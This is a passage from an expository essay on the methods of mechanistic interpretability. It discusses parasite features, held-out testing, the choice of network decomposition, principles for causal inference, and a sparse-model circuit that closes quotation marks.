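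The swap has changed $n$ from −1 to 2, so the model now writes "are". The experimenter seems to have changed only the gender, but the map has carried the difference in $g$ over to $n$, a route that doesn't exist in the model. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature and found such features in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In the invented example, the model's ordinary behaviour reveals the mistake, because the unaltered model writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". A high score on swaps should therefore not replace checking what the unaltered model does.

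Researchers can also require a map to work on new inputs. The proof guarantees only that some map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited sample. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible Pythia maps on new sentences, the maps did very well if the names had appeared in the maps' training data but scored low if they hadn't. Testing on new inputs is the same safeguard as using held-out data for a model of behaviour, and its strength depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training data.

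### From relevance to role to organisation

Philosophers also question the idea that a network has one correct set of parts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. Larger simplified copies of the model tended to divide the contexts more finely. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that such splitting is a problem only if there is a single true decomposition to find. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them is the real mechanism, and choose the level that suits their question. That is reasonable, but a shortcut or a parasite feature misdescribes the causes at any level.

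Williams and colleagues also think that researchers who look inside networks undervalue behaviour. Unusual inputs and patterns of error can reveal which algorithm a system uses. For example, someone who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85. A model that combines the correct last digit with a rough estimate of the sum might make that mistake too, but it might also answer 105, which forgetting to carry can't explain.

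Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out more specific requirements. They start from the warning that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

1. Treat the choice of parts, such as units, features or circuits, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses.
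3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Distinguish knowing what each part does from knowing how the parts depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same in other conditions and other networks, and reconsider the choice of parts if necessary.

The third and fourth principles describe a progression from causal relevance to causal role to organisation. Haiku's addition circuit illustrates what each stage requires.

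| Stage | What researchers have to show | Evidence from Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing the part changes the answer | Suppressing the "6 and 9" features spreads the answer over several nearby numbers |
| Causal role | The answer changes as the proposed job predicts | Replacing "6 and 9" with "9 and 9" changes 1995 to 1998 |
| Organisation | Parts affect one another as the circuit predicts | Suppressing the last-digit features leaves the rough size mostly intact, and the reverse |

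This is better evidence than a matching output, though the unexpected answer of 91 suggests that the account of the organisation is incomplete.

Like brains, language models can compensate for damage. When researchers disable some attention components, later ones can partly make up for the loss.

As an example of organisation, Hu and colleagues describe mice that must briefly remember a planned movement. Neurons on both sides of the brain stay active during the delay. One side might maintain the plan alone, each might keep a separate copy, or the two might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay. Either side can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other, which recordings from the undisturbed brain would not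 have shown.

Hu and colleagues add that a mechanism in a trained network is only a hypothesis about whatever the network was trained on. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe networks that predicted simulated orbits accurately but failed at related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned the Newtonian laws behind the orbits. Serre and Pavlick similarly question whether Centaur has learned the processes behind human thought.

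### Training the original to be simple

Another approach is to make the language model itself easier to understand, so that no simplified copy is needed. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could still do a given task.

One task was to end a piece of text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. The circuit the researchers found is small enough to follow by hand. Two units in an early layer detect the quotation mark and its kind. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed the task without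 the circuit.

These circuits are parts of the model that does the task, so we don't need to check whether a copy works the same way. Because the model has so few connections, it also has less room for the spare circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in small networks. But restricting the connections makes a model less capable for its size and increases the compute needed to train it, so the most capable models are not built this way. A large dense model also closes quotation marks correctly, but it may use a different circuit. Gao and colleagues have begun to link sparse models to existing dense ones. A convincing link would have to predict what happens in the large model when someone changes the signal for the kind of quotation mark.
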